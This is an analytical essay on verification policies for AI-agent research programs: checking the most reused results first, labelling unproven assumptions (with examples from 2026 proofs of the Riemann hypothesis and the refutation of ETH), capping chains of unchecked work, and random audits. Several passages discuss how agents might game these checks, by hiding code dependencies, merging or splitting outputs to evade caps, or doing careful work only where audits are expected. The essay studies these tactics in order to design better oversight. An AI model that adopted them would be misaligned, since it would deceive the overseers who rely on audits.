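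Forecasts of reuse can also go wrong. Isager, van 't Veer and Lakens use average yearly citations because totals favour old papers. At ten citations a year, a three-year-old paper has 30 citations and a nine-year-old paper has 90. But the yearly average overestimates future citations for papers that people have lost interest in, and underestimates them for papers that attract little notice for years before becoming popular. Random audits that sample results in proportion to expected reuse would need the same forecasts.

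Another objection is that heavily used results may be the safest, because many people have had a chance to notice any fault. Isager, van Aert and colleagues give the example of the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. Hundreds of psychology classes reproduce it every year, so another 20 replications would add almost nothing. The priority score can account for this through p. If past use had lowered M's chance of being wrong from 5% to 3%, checking it would avert only 0.75 expected losses, and D and X would be the better choice even with 20 hours.

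Repeated use should lower p only to the extent that an error would have caused a visible failure. Someone would probably notice a bug that crashes a program within 24 experiments, but a metric that slightly overstates every model's honesty could go unnoticed in all of them, because each experiment would still produce a plausible number. Heavy reuse is therefore better evidence of correctness for code that either works or crashes than for a metric.

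The last objection is that citations measure attention rather than dependence. Pittelkow and colleagues point out that papers can attract citations through controversy, scandal or flawed methods, and FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study*, a guide for researchers planning replications, notes that authors may cite a study as a negative example. None of these citations means a later finding would fail if the cited one were wrong. This is a serious problem when applying the policy of checking the most reused results first to published papers, but less serious for a program that records which files and results its agents use.

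Such a program should count indirect uses as well as direct ones. A dataset that agents used only once, to build M, can still have 25 downstream results. Usage records can also miscount dependence, because an agent may load a dataset that has no effect on its conclusion, or copy a function into its own code without recording where it came from. Isager, van Aert and colleagues warn that researchers could promote a study online to raise its replication value and win funding to repeat it. An agent penalized for failed checks during training would have the opposite incentive, and might learn to copy code in ways that hide how many results depend on that code.

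## The case for labelling unproven assumptions and building on them

Mathematicians often build on unproven statements. A conditional theorem has the form "if H, then T", where H is an unproven hypothesis. Its proof is complete even while H is open, because it only has to show that T follows from H. If someone later proves H, T follows, while if someone refutes H, the theorem is still true but no longer gives any reason to believe T. A research program could likewise label each result with its unproven assumptions and let other agents build on it without waiting for a check.

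The best argument for this policy is how much mathematicians would have lost by waiting. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, was open for more than 160 years. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that by the time the hypothesis was proved in November 2026, mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of that work was ready to use as soon as the hypothesis was proved.

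A conditional theorem can become half of the proof of an unconditional one. Erich Hecke showed that if a version of the Riemann hypothesis holds, the class numbers of imaginary quadratic fields (a measure of how badly unique factorization fails in certain number systems) grow without limit. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn proved the same conclusion assuming the hypothesis is false. One of the two assumptions must be true, so the conclusion is true.

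In the running example, 24 results rely on metric M, which takes 20 hours to check. With labels, agents can start on all 24 immediately and mark each one "if M is valid". If M passes its check, the program removes the condition from all 24. If M fails, the labels show which results to withdraw. Labels also make it less likely that someone will treat one of the 24 as established before M is checked, for instance in an overall safety assessment. They don't reduce wasted work, so at 20 hours per affected result, the expected loss from a faulty M is still 25 hours.

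To be useful later, a label has to record:

- the exact assumption, and not only its usual name
- which steps of the argument use it
- the weakest version of the assumption that those steps need
- the evidence for it, and whether anyone has since proved or refuted it
- any other assumption that would support the same result

Mathematicians' labels had an unusually hard test in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems settled several hypotheses that many papers had assumed.

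### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. A zero is a value of s at which the function equals zero. Cook (2026), in *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a ladder of increasingly general hypotheses:

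- The Riemann hypothesis (RH) states that every zero with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly ½.
- The generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH) makes the same claim after replacing the 1s on top of the fractions with a Dirichlet character, a repeating pattern of weights. One such pattern gives +1 to numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, −1 to those that leave 3, and 0 to even numbers.
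- The extended Riemann hypothesis (ERH) makes the claim for Dedekind zeta functions. There is one of these for every number field, which is a number system made by adding roots of polynomials, such as √2, to the ordinary fractions.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis (RH) and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis (GRH), found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof covers only the zeta function and the functions built from Dirichlet characters (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the RH part a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

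Theorems that assume only RH are now unconditional. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, under RH, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than (√x ln x)/(8π) for every x ≥ 2,657. At x = 1 trillion, the estimate is off by less than 1.1 million, out of about 37.6 billion primes. GRH gives similar bounds for primes that leave a given remainder on division, such as primes ending in 7.

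Many of these theorems never needed the full RH. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker, ruling out only zeros with a real part above 1 − ε, for some positive ε. OpenAI announced a proof of it on October 6, and *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) reports that ε was ⅛ in the first version. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that "the vast majority of consequences of RH already follow from quasi-RH" (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026). An author who wrote "assuming RH" but needed only the weaker statement could have dropped the condition six weeks earlier. But someone has to reread the proofs to find such theorems, unless their labels record the weakest assumption that suffices.

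ERH was still open for number fields in general at the start of December. Axiom Math (2026), in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, proved it for two large families, the totally real fields and the CM fields. The paper is also a good example of labelling because it names three published results that it uses without reproving. The Lean proof deduces the main theorems from those three results.

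### Miller's test and Hooley's theorem

Gary Miller's 1976 theorem on primality testing is a well-known conditional result that shows how much depends on the exact hypothesis. His fast test for whether a number n is prime raises various bases to certain powers and checks the remainders on division by n. A prime passes with every base, while a composite number fails with some. The bases with which a composite n passes all belong to a restricted group of remainders. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet characters holds, some number below 2(ln n)² is outside that group, so trying every base up to that limit settles whether n is prime. For a 100-digit number, that means about 106,000 bases. Miller's test became unconditional in November 2026, but the practical gain is small because a slower test from 2002 already needed no hypothesis.

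In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved both parts of Emil Artin's 1927 conjecture about primitive roots, assuming the Riemann hypothesis for certain Dedekind zeta functions. The number 10 is a primitive root modulo 7 because its powers leave every remainder from 1 to 6 when divided by 7. Artin conjectured that every whole number except −1 and the perfect squares is a primitive root modulo infinitely many primes, and he suggested how common those primes are.

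*The least prime with a given primitive root* (Johnston and Naik, 2026) sets out the test behind these arguments. A number g is a primitive root modulo a prime p unless, for some prime ℓ, p leaves remainder 1 when divided by ℓ and g^((p−1)/ℓ) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. The first condition involves only remainders of p, so Dirichlet characters can handle it. The second generally involves more than that, so Hooley counted the primes that meet it using number fields that contain an ℓth root of g and all the ℓth roots of 1. For g = 2 and ℓ = 3, the field is neither totally real nor CM, so even Axiom Math's new theorem doesn't cover it.

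The part of Artin's conjecture about infinitely many primes no longer needs Hooley's assumption. On October 12, Cureton and Thorner (2026) proved a quasi-Riemann hypothesis for every number field in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*. According to Axiom Math's list of its publications, Manjul Bhargava used it the next day to show that each number in the conjecture is a primitive root for a positive proportion of primes. That implies infinitely many primes, but Hooley's exact proportion is a stronger claim.

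*A non-abelian large sieve and Artin's primitive root conjecture* (2026) derives Artin's conjecture from an unproven inequality instead of a Riemann hypothesis. If the Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions turned out to be false, a label listing both assumptions would show that the conjecture still had some support.

Johnston and Naik's own main theorem shows why nobody can simply delete "assuming GRH" from old papers. The theorem puts an upper limit on the smallest prime for which g is a primitive root, with few exceptions, and "assuming GRH" covers the whole argument. Some steps count primes by their remainders, and Alpöge's proof is enough for those. Another step uses a conditional form of the Chebotarev density theorem, which counts the primes that behave in a given way in a number field. That step needs the hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions, so the theorem as a whole is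 still conditional.

| Result | Hypothesis it assumes | Status on December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schoenfeld's bound on the number of primes | RH | Unconditional |
| Miller's primality test | GRH for Dirichlet characters | Unconditional |
| Hooley's exact proportion | RH for certain Dedekind zeta functions | Conditional |
| Johnston and Naik's bound | Both of the above generalizations | Conditional |

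Inconsistent names make matters worse. Cook uses "GRH" for Dirichlet characters, while Johnston and Naik use it for Dedekind zeta functions, as did Axiom Math in October when it wrote that GRH "remains open". Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives "Extended Riemann Hypothesis" as another name for the Dirichlet version, and Miller used that name too. A program that searched for "assuming GRH" on November 21 and marked every match as proved would have wrongly cleared Johnston and Naik's theorem and missed Miller's test, which had become unconditional.

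### When the assumption turns out to be false

In October 2026, by contrast, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes two assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and a stronger version, SETH. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each with up to three alternatives, such as "x or y or not z". ETH held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. SETH held that as the number of alternatives per condition grows, no algorithm can stay much faster than trying all 2^n choices. The new algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

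Researchers had used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard. Lance Fortnow gives several examples in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). One is that, under SETH, the orthogonal vectors problem (deciding whether any two vectors in a list are at right angles) can't be solved much faster than by comparing every pair. Fortnow points out that the failure of ETH and SETH doesn't make such conclusions false, but each needs another argument.

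A SAT problem can be turned into an orthogonal vectors problem by splitting its n variables into two halves and listing all 2^(n/2) ways of setting each half. Each setting becomes a vector with one entry per condition, equal to 0 if the setting satisfies that condition and 1 if it doesn't. Two vectors, one from each half, are orthogonal exactly when their settings together satisfy every condition. A much faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors would therefore speed up SAT. But a faster algorithm for SAT doesn't speed up orthogonal vectors, so OpenAI's result leaves open whether orthogonal vectors can be solved much faster.

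In Fortnow's Clique example, by contrast, the lower bound is false as well as unsupported. Clique asks whether a network of n points contains k points that are all connected to one another, and ETH implied that solving it takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c. But Clique also translates back into 3-SAT. The translation gives each point a variable, forbids the variables of any two unconnected points from both being true, and adds a counting circuit to check that at least k variables are true. The circuit's size is proportional to n, so the number of variables is too, and the new algorithm solves Clique in fewer than 2^(cn) steps for large n, however small c is. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane had established this two-way link between the problems by 2001.

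When one problem is translated into another, the size of the result matters as well as the direction of the translation. According to Fortnow, the new algorithm brings no improvement for the Travelling Salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

Refuting an assumption also doesn't always change what anyone should do. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A program that had cited ETH as a reason not to spend a week looking for a practical 3-SAT solver could therefore reasonably keep its plans, though one that had cited it as proof that no faster method exists would have to withdraw the claim.

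Researchers have built similar arguments on two further assumptions. One is that deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, known as the 3SUM problem, takes roughly n² steps. The other is that finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, known as the all-pairs shortest paths problem, takes roughly n³ steps.

A faster algorithm for shortest paths would give faster algorithms for other problems through reductions. Suppose the links in a network have positive or negative weights, and we want to know whether any triangle has a negative total. We can make four copies of the points, with links running only from each copy to the next. A route from a point in the first copy to the same point in the fourth is then a triangle, so the shortest such route is the triangle with the lowest total. Any faster algorithm for shortest paths therefore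 finds negative triangles faster. Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams showed in 2010 that a group of problems is equivalent in this way, meaning that if one has an algorithm with an exponent below 3, they all do.

Many of the best-known reductions for 3SUM run only one way. For example, to test whether any three numbers in a set add to zero, we can turn each number a into a point (a, a³). Three different points of this kind are on a line exactly when their numbers add to zero, so a fast test for three points on a line would solve 3SUM quickly. But a fast method for 3SUM doesn't tell us whether an arbitrary set of points has three on a line. Refuting the 3SUM assumption would therefore remove the main evidence that the geometric problem is hard, but would not provide a faster algorithm for it. If a program stores which way each reduction runs and how much larger it makes the problem,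 it can work out automatically which conclusions a refutation disproves and which only lose support.

### Missing and vague labels

The most prominent hypotheses are usually labelled, but gaps in a proof that everyone believes to be finished are easier to overlook. In the early 1980s, group theorists announced that they had classified the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite groups, and other mathematicians soon relied on the result. But the treatment of one family, the quasithin groups, was incomplete until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of more than a thousand pages in 2004. Many papers from those two decades mentioned that they used the classification, but fewer treated it as an assumption, so a reader could easily take their theorems to be unconditional.

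A smaller problem turned up in October 2026, when Axiom Math's engineers were translating a published proof of one of the classification's key theorems into Lean and found counterexamples to an assertion it used. The classification was unaffected because other proofs of the same theorem remain valid. But if the graph had recorded only the faulty proof, it would have shown the classification as unsupported.

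Labelling an assumption keeps it visible but doesn't give anyone a reason to spend years proving it. In his 2013 book on the representations of certain symmetry groups, James Arthur clearly labelled what was unproven, citing several papers of his own that he had not yet published. Other researchers built on the book anyway. Eleven years later, Hiraku Atobe and five colleagues supplied most of the missing arguments, but left Arthur's classification conditional on one further result, the twisted weighted fundamental lemma.

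### How Lean tracks unproven steps

Lean can keep such labels automatically. An author who hasn't proved a step can write "sorry" in place of the proof, and Lean will accept the file with a warning. The American Institute of Mathematics has a list of open problems, each stated precisely in Lean with "sorry" as its proof. Other theorems can use these statements straight away. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, and any "sorry" appears there as an extra axiom.

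In August 2026, OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten results with a "sorry" count of zero. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) explains that a count of zero means no step was left unproven. The full list of axioms is a better test than the count, because an author can declare an unproven statement an axiom without writing "sorry".

The list of axioms shows that a theorem relies on an unproven step, but not which one. Authors can avoid this by making the assumption an explicit input. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, contains a formal statement of RH, so an author can write a theorem that takes a proof of it as input. Anyone can now supply Alpöge's proof and get the unconditional theorem in one line. Lean checks that the proof matches the assumption, which it can't do when a paper only says "assuming GRH", so it will reject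 Alpöge's proof if the theorem needs the hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions instead.

Large projects also use blueprints, web documents that divide a proof into lemmas and show the links between them. They are similar in spirit to the blueprints Ma proposes for research papers, but are a separate tool. Colours show which statements and proofs are already in Lean. One project that used a blueprint began in 2020, when Peter Scholze publicly backed an effort to check a proof of his that he wasn't entirely sure of (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Blueprints let contributors prove later lemmas while earlier ones are still open, which applies the labelling policy on a small scale. However, contributors enter the links by hand, so a blueprint can omit a dependency until Lean has the finished proof.

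Even with Lean, people can describe their assumptions vaguely. Axiom Math describes one of its theorems as verified "conditional on two stated literature inputs" and another as verified "assuming existing literature". Readers of the first description know how many outside results to look for, but readers of the second would have to open the Lean files to find out. Many results have no such files, or only partial ones. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that only 42% of the results in OpenAI's early October release came with a complete Lean proof.

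An assumption can be labelled precisely without software. Rubinstein's draft guide to the proof of RH, written for human readers, reduces the hypothesis to 13 numbered statements that the guide itself doesn't prove, and identifies which inputs come from the Lean version. The numbered statements show anyone who wants to help finish the explanation where to start.

### Labels on empirical results

Experiments are harder to label because they rest on more assumptions. Suppose an agent finds that a training method makes models more honest, using metric M and dataset D. The finding depends on the assumptions that M measures honesty, that the labels in D are correct, that the test conversations resemble real use, and that none of those conversations leaked into the training data, among others. If there are 20 assumptions, each independently 95% likely to hold, the chance that all hold is only 36%.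 A label that lists all 20 may be accurate, but readers won't know from it which ones to worry about.

The link from assumptions to conclusion is also weaker in an experiment than in a conditional theorem. In the theorem, T follows from H with certainty, so once someone has checked the proof, only H remains to be settled. In an experiment, all the assumptions could be true and the conclusion still false, because of chance or an explanation that nobody considered. Labelling M as unchecked therefore doesn't remove the need to check the experiment that used it.

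Empirical assumptions can also be partly true. M could work well on short conversations and badly on long ones, or it could slightly overstate every model's honesty. "If M is valid" is then about as vague as "assuming GRH". A better label would state how wrong the assumption can be before the conclusion fails. If the training method raised scores on M by 12 points, the label could be "unless M overstates the method's benefit by 12 points or more". An agent can test that directly, and a fault in M that adds three points to the measured benefit wouldn't overturn the finding that the method helps.

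Epidemiologists have reasoned this way for decades. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered whether some hidden trait caused both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. To explain the whole difference, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. They couldn't prove that no such trait existed, but they could state how common it would have to be for a sceptic to be right.

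Mathematicians can often calculate this kind of tolerance. Johnston and Naik noticed a mistake in an earlier paper they relied on, corrected the error term, and saw that it was still too small to affect their theorem. In an experiment, the tolerance is usually an estimate that rests on its own assumptions.

The hardest assumptions to label are the ones nobody notices. Lean won't accept a proof with an unstated step, which is how Axiom Math's engineers found the false assertion in a published argument. No comparable program can reject an experiment whose author forgot to mention that the test questions were all in English. A second agent could look for missing assumptions before anyone reuses the result, but it might overlook the same ones if it has the same training as the first.

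Labels can also let agents avoid difficult work. If an agent receives as much credit for "the method works if M is valid" as for showing that the method works, it has little reason to check M, and the program could fill up with findings that all depend on the same few untested assumptions. Defenders of the policy can reply that labels would at least make this dependence visible. The program could count the results that depend on each assumption and test the most common assumptions first, which it couldn't do if they were hidden in prose. For that to work, agents have to describe the same assumption in the same words, and each result has to inherit the labels of every earlier result it depends on, including any that an agent left out when it summarized a finding.

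## The case for limiting how far unchecked results may be chained

A program can label all its assumptions and still let agents build a chain of 50 unchecked results. If the first is wrong, the other 49 may be worthless. A cap on unverified depth prevents this by requiring a check before a chain grows too long. With a cap of nine, an agent can add a tenth result to nine unchecked ones, but the chain must pass a check before anyone adds an eleventh. A hidden error in that chain can then spoil at most ten results, including the one that contains it.

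The main advantage of a depth cap is that the program can enforce it just by counting the unchecked results in a chain. A priority score, by contrast, needs estimates of how likely each result is to be wrong and how much later work will rely on it. The cap is most useful in a new line of research, where nobody can yet tell which results will matter.

### How often to check a chain

Supercomputers have a similar problem. Cosmic radiation can flip a bit in memory, and the machine keeps computing with the wrong data. Engineers call this a silent error, because nothing looks wrong until the bad data affects the output. *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2016) describes a defence in which the machine periodically checks its data and saves a copy if the check passes. If the check fails, the machine goes back to the last saved copy and redoes the work since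 then.

Suppose a check costs as much as V steps of work, each step goes wrong with probability r, and the program checks after every W steps. The checks add V/W to the cost of each step. A segment of W steps contains an error with probability of about rW, and redoing it takes W steps, so the program redoes about rW² steps per segment, or rW for each step of useful work. The total overhead is therefore:

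overhead ≈ V/W + rW

Longer segments reduce the first term and increase the second. The total overhead is lowest when the two terms are equal, at W = √(V/r), where it is 2√(rV). Aupy and colleagues also include the overhead of saving a copy, which a research program can usually ignore.

If a check takes as much work as one step and 1% of steps go wrong, the program should check every 10 steps. Checks then add 10% to the work and redoing failed segments adds about another 10%, for an overhead of about 20%. The true figure is slightly higher because a redone segment can go wrong again. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for AI agents, in which the overhead is (1 + V/W)/(1 − r)^W − 1, where V is the work per check measured in steps, W is the number of steps between checks, and r is the error rate per step. Here the formula gives 21.6%. The overhead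 would be 102% if the program checked after every step, and 176% if it checked a 100-step chain only at the end, because all 100 steps are right only 37% of the time.

| Cost of a check | Error rate per step | Best interval, √(V/r) | Approximate overhead | Exact overhead at that interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1% | 10 steps | 20% | 22% |
| ¼ step | 1% | 5 steps | 10% | 10% |
| 1 step | 0.25% | 20 steps | 10% | 10% |
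| 4 steps | 1% | 20 steps | 40% | 47% |
| 10 steps | 10% | 10 steps | 200% | 474% |

Because of the square root, the interval changes slowly. If a check takes a quarter of the work, the program should check twice as often, and if errors become four times rarer, it can wait twice as long between checks. Rough estimates of V and r are good enough. In the first row, checking every 5 steps would raise the exact overhead only to 26%, and checking every 20 would raise it only to 28%.

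The approximation fails in the last row, where errors are common and checks take a lot of work. Only 35% of attempts at a ten-step segment pass, so the program redoes each segment almost twice on average. By the exact formula, the best interval is six steps, but the overhead is still about 400%. Better agents or checks that take less work would help such a program more than a better interval would.

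### What the formula assumes

In the formula, one check covers the whole segment and takes the same amount of work however long the segment is. Some research checks come close to this. A replication by another team, using its own data and metric, could expose an error anywhere in the chain beneath a finding. Rerunning the last experiment on the same dataset could not, so it shouldn't reset the unverified depth to zero. If a checker has to go through the results one at a time, a segment twice as long takes twice as long to check. Zhao and colleagues show that it is then best to check after every step, because waiting saves no checking work and lets errors spread.

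It also assumes that redoing the work gives another chance to get it right. That is reasonable for errors caused by cosmic rays, but an agent with a faulty template will probably repeat the mistake. Someone has to find the fault first, which takes longer in a long segment. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise AI agents and found that they usually looked for errors by reading the agent's history from the beginning. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, though one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." Zhou and colleagues then built a model that chooses when to check, accounting for the time people take to diagnose and correct errors. In a second study, with 48 people, its intermediate checks cut the time to finish a task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end.

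Zhao and colleagues tested their version of the square-root formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong. For checks equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 model calls, the most efficient intervals they tried were 4, 8 and 16 steps. The formula gives about 4.5, 9 and 18. The two sets agree well, especially since the error rate varied sharply within a chain. But the checker was a short program that could always compute the right answer, and a research program seldom has such a checker.

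Checking only at the end also did badly on a less convenient task. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), 58.4% of the false figures planted in a four-agent reporting pipeline survived when a check ran after the last agent, but only 16.2% survived when the same check ran after every agent. Part of that gap comes from the test's design, because no agent was left to correct what the final check found.

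### Cheap checks between full ones

A program can also run quick, unreliable checks between its full ones. Suppose it runs a full check every ten steps and adds a quick check after the fifth that catches half of the errors made by then. Half of all errors arise in the first five steps, so the quick check catches a quarter of the total. Each catch saves five of the ten steps that the program would otherwise have to redo, which reduces redone work by an eighth. If the program then adjusts the interval between full checks to suit, it saves work overall as long as the quick check takes less than a seventh as much work as the full one.

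Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2016), in *Coping with Recall and Precision of Soft Error Detectors*, worked out which quick, imperfect checks to use and how many. The best choice is usually the check with the highest c/(2 − c) per second of running time, where c is the fraction of errors it catches. They applied this to a hypothetical supercomputer on which a full check and saving a copy take ten minutes each. With full checks alone, the overhead was 39%. Adding 33 three-second checks between full ones reduced it to 30%, although each caught only 50% of errors. Six thirty-second checks that each caught 95% reduced it slightly less, to 32%.

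Frequent checks can do harm if they are unreliable. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues prove that when errors are rare, the best plan omits quick checks that raise false alarms, because every alarm sends the machine back to its last saved copy. This rule is too strict for research, where someone can look into an alarm before discarding any work. But *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that a coding agent solved 72.3% of its tasks when a trained checker intervened at 0.47% of steps, and 67.2% when the checker intervened at every step.

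These calculations also assume that a check has the same chance of catching an error each time it runs, even if it has already missed that error. If so, weak checks can control errors in a chain of any length. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models agents that check their inputs at each step. If 1% of steps introduce a new error and the checks catch half of the errors in the inputs, the share of wrong results settles at about 2%. Even perfect input checks would leave 1%, because they run before the current step introduces its own errors. But if the checks always miss the same kinds of error, those errors build up however often the checks run.

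There may be no check that catches every error. *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Benoit, Herault and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that are hard to detect at first but grow as the computation continues. Suppose every error becomes detectable within ten steps, counting the step where it occurs. If a check passes after step 18, the work up to step 9 must be sound, but an error in steps 10 to 18 could still be hidden. The machine therefore keeps an older saved copy and returns to it when a check fails. In simulations, this was usually faster than repeating each segment until two answers matched, which at least doubles the work. A research program can also return to an older result, but it has no guarantee that the result is sound, because an error in a metric may never grow large enough to notice.

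### From a chain to a graph

Most research results rely on several others, so their dependencies form a graph and not a single chain. In a graph, depth is a poor measure of risk. These three findings have different kinds of unchecked support, with errors that are independent of one another:

| Finding | Unchecked results upstream | Unverified depth | Number unchecked | Sum of error probabilities | Chance that at least one is wrong |
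|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A chain of 5, each 1% likely to be wrong | 5 | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| B | 20 separate datasets, each 2% likely to be wrong | 1 | 20 | 40% | 33% |
| C | 2 separate metrics, each 15% likely to be wrong | 1 | 2 | 30% | 28% |

A depth cap of three would block A, the safest of the three, and allow B and C. A cap of ten unchecked upstream results would block B but allow C. A cap of 10% on the summed error probability would block B and C and allow A, which is the right outcome if any upstream error would ruin the finding.

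The sum of the upstream error probabilities is also an upper limit on the chance that at least one upstream result is wrong, even if the errors are related. But to compute it, the program needs an error probability for every result, and avoiding such estimates was a large part of the case for a cap. A new program could start by capping the number of unchecked upstream results, which requires only the dependency graph, and switch to capping the sum once it has a record of errors to estimate from.

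Some evidence from AI agents supports counting inputs. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) inserted faults into more than 100 agent workflows and measured the damage to the final answer. Steps that combined many inputs were more vulnerable. Faults in the middle of a workflow did the least harm because later steps often corrected them, so a cap that treats every upstream error as fatal is somewhat pessimistic. The number of steps that used a faulty output made little difference. This is only weak evidence against checking heavily reused results, because the study measured damage to one final answer and not to many separate findings.

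None of these caps limits how many results can rely on the same mistake. If all 24 results downstream of metric M used it directly, each would have an unverified depth of one and a single unchecked result upstream. To bound the damage in a graph, the program also has to limit how many results may rely on any one unchecked result.

As a rough rule for both chains and graphs, the program should run a check when the chance of an upstream error, multiplied by the work it would have to redo, exceeds the work of checking. In the ten-step chain, a 10% chance of losing ten steps is an expected loss of one step, which is exactly the work the check takes. This rule is Deming's, applied to a whole segment instead of a single result.

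### Evasion and exploratory work

A cap on the number of results gives agents a reason to change what counts as a result. An agent that has reached its depth limit can merge four steps into one large output, and an agent with too many datasets can combine them into one file. Results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that merging steps reduces reliability. GPT-6 Astra got every link right in 64 of 70 chains when it answered 16 linked mathematics problems in a single call, and in all 70 when it worked one problem at a time with a check after each. The single call also needed less than half as much input, so an agent might merge steps just to save input, without intending to evade the cap.

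Splitting is easier to deal with. An agent might divide a finding that relies on 20 unchecked datasets into two that rely on ten each, and then combine them. If the program counts indirect dependencies, the combined finding still exceeds the cap, because it has 22 unchecked results upstream (the 20 datasets and the two smaller findings). To account for merged results, the program can measure unchecked work in hours of agent time or logged operations instead of counting outputs. A cap on summed error probability is also harder to evade, if someone other than the agent estimates the probabilities.

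Researchers might reasonably worry more about delay. Much exploratory work leads nowhere, and checking a chain of guesses every few steps wastes effort on ideas that the program would soon have dropped. One remedy is to let agents continue while a check runs. In Ro and colleagues' system, agents can work ahead only until the check finishes, and users can set a tighter limit. If the check changes the result, the system discards the work that depended on it, unless the change is trivial. If checks confirm 80% of results and an agent gets five steps ahead each time, it wastes an average of one step per check. On a set of coding tasks, the system cut the average time to a fully checked answer by 48.7%, compared with waiting for each check.

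A simpler remedy is to apply the cap only to results that feed decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or what to include in an overall safety assessment. Agents could then explore chains of any length, as long as they labelled their results as unchecked. Suppose a program explores 20 chains of 30 steps each and uses only one. Checking all of them every ten steps would take 60 checks, while checking only the one it uses would take three. At a 1% error rate per step, that chain has a 26% chance of containing a mistake, so the program should allow time to redo part of it.

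The difficulty is defining what counts as a decision. If a faulty metric gives a promising method a low score, an agent may abandon the method before any result reaches the stage where the cap applies. A program could also count dropping a line of work as a decision and check the metric first.

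## The case for auditing results at random

A priority score or a depth cap leaves some results unchecked, and agents may be able to tell which ones. With random audits, the program waits until agents have finished their work, then picks results at random and checks only those. Any result could be picked, so agents can't save their careful work for the ones that will be checked.

Random auditing also doesn't require guessing where the errors are. A program that has checked only its most reused results can't tell how often the others are wrong. A random sample measures that rate directly, and the program can use the rate to apply Deming's rule or set a depth cap.

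Unpredictable audits deter bad work only if the penalty for getting caught is large enough. Suppose that, in training, an agent gains one point for each bad result it submits and loses a fixed number of points if an audit exposes it. If each result has a 10% chance of being audited and an audit catches 70% of bad results, then 7% of bad results are exposed, so the penalty has to exceed about 14 points to deter the agent.

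### What a clean sample can show

Manufacturers call this kind of checking acceptance sampling. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* traces its early use to the US military's testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet uses it up, so the military could not test them all, but skipping the tests would have risked failures in battle. Harold Dodge proposed testing a random sample from each batch and using the results to accept or reject the whole batch.

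If a fraction p of a large batch is wrong, a random sample of n results contains at least one wrong result with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| Share of results that are wrong | Sample of 50 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 92% | 99% | nearly 100% |

A program that accepts any batch with no errors in a sample of 50 would accept 61% of batches in which 1% of results are wrong, but only 8% of those in which 5% are wrong. NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is meant for deciding whether to accept a batch, not for estimating its quality, though a research program will usually need that estimate too.

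When an audit finds no errors, statisticians use the rule of three. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen results is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n. If an audit of 300 results finds no errors, the error rate is therefore below about 1% at 95% confidence, assuming the audit catches every error. With a rate of 1% or higher, a sample of 300 would contain no errors at most 5% of the time. If the auditors found six errors in the 300, the best estimate would be 2%, with a 95% range of about 0.7% to 4.3%.

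Auditing 300 random results gives nearly the same bound whether the program produces 10,000 results or a million, so random audits become more attractive as agents produce more. But a 1% bound on a million results allows for up to 10,000 wrong ones. An overall rate is also a poor guide to the error rate for any one kind of work. If the 300 audits cover six kinds of result equally, each kind has only 50 audits and a bound of 6%. And if each audit takes five hours, as it does for dataset D, 300 of them take 1,500 hours, so a small program may never get a useful bound.

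### Errors that auditors miss

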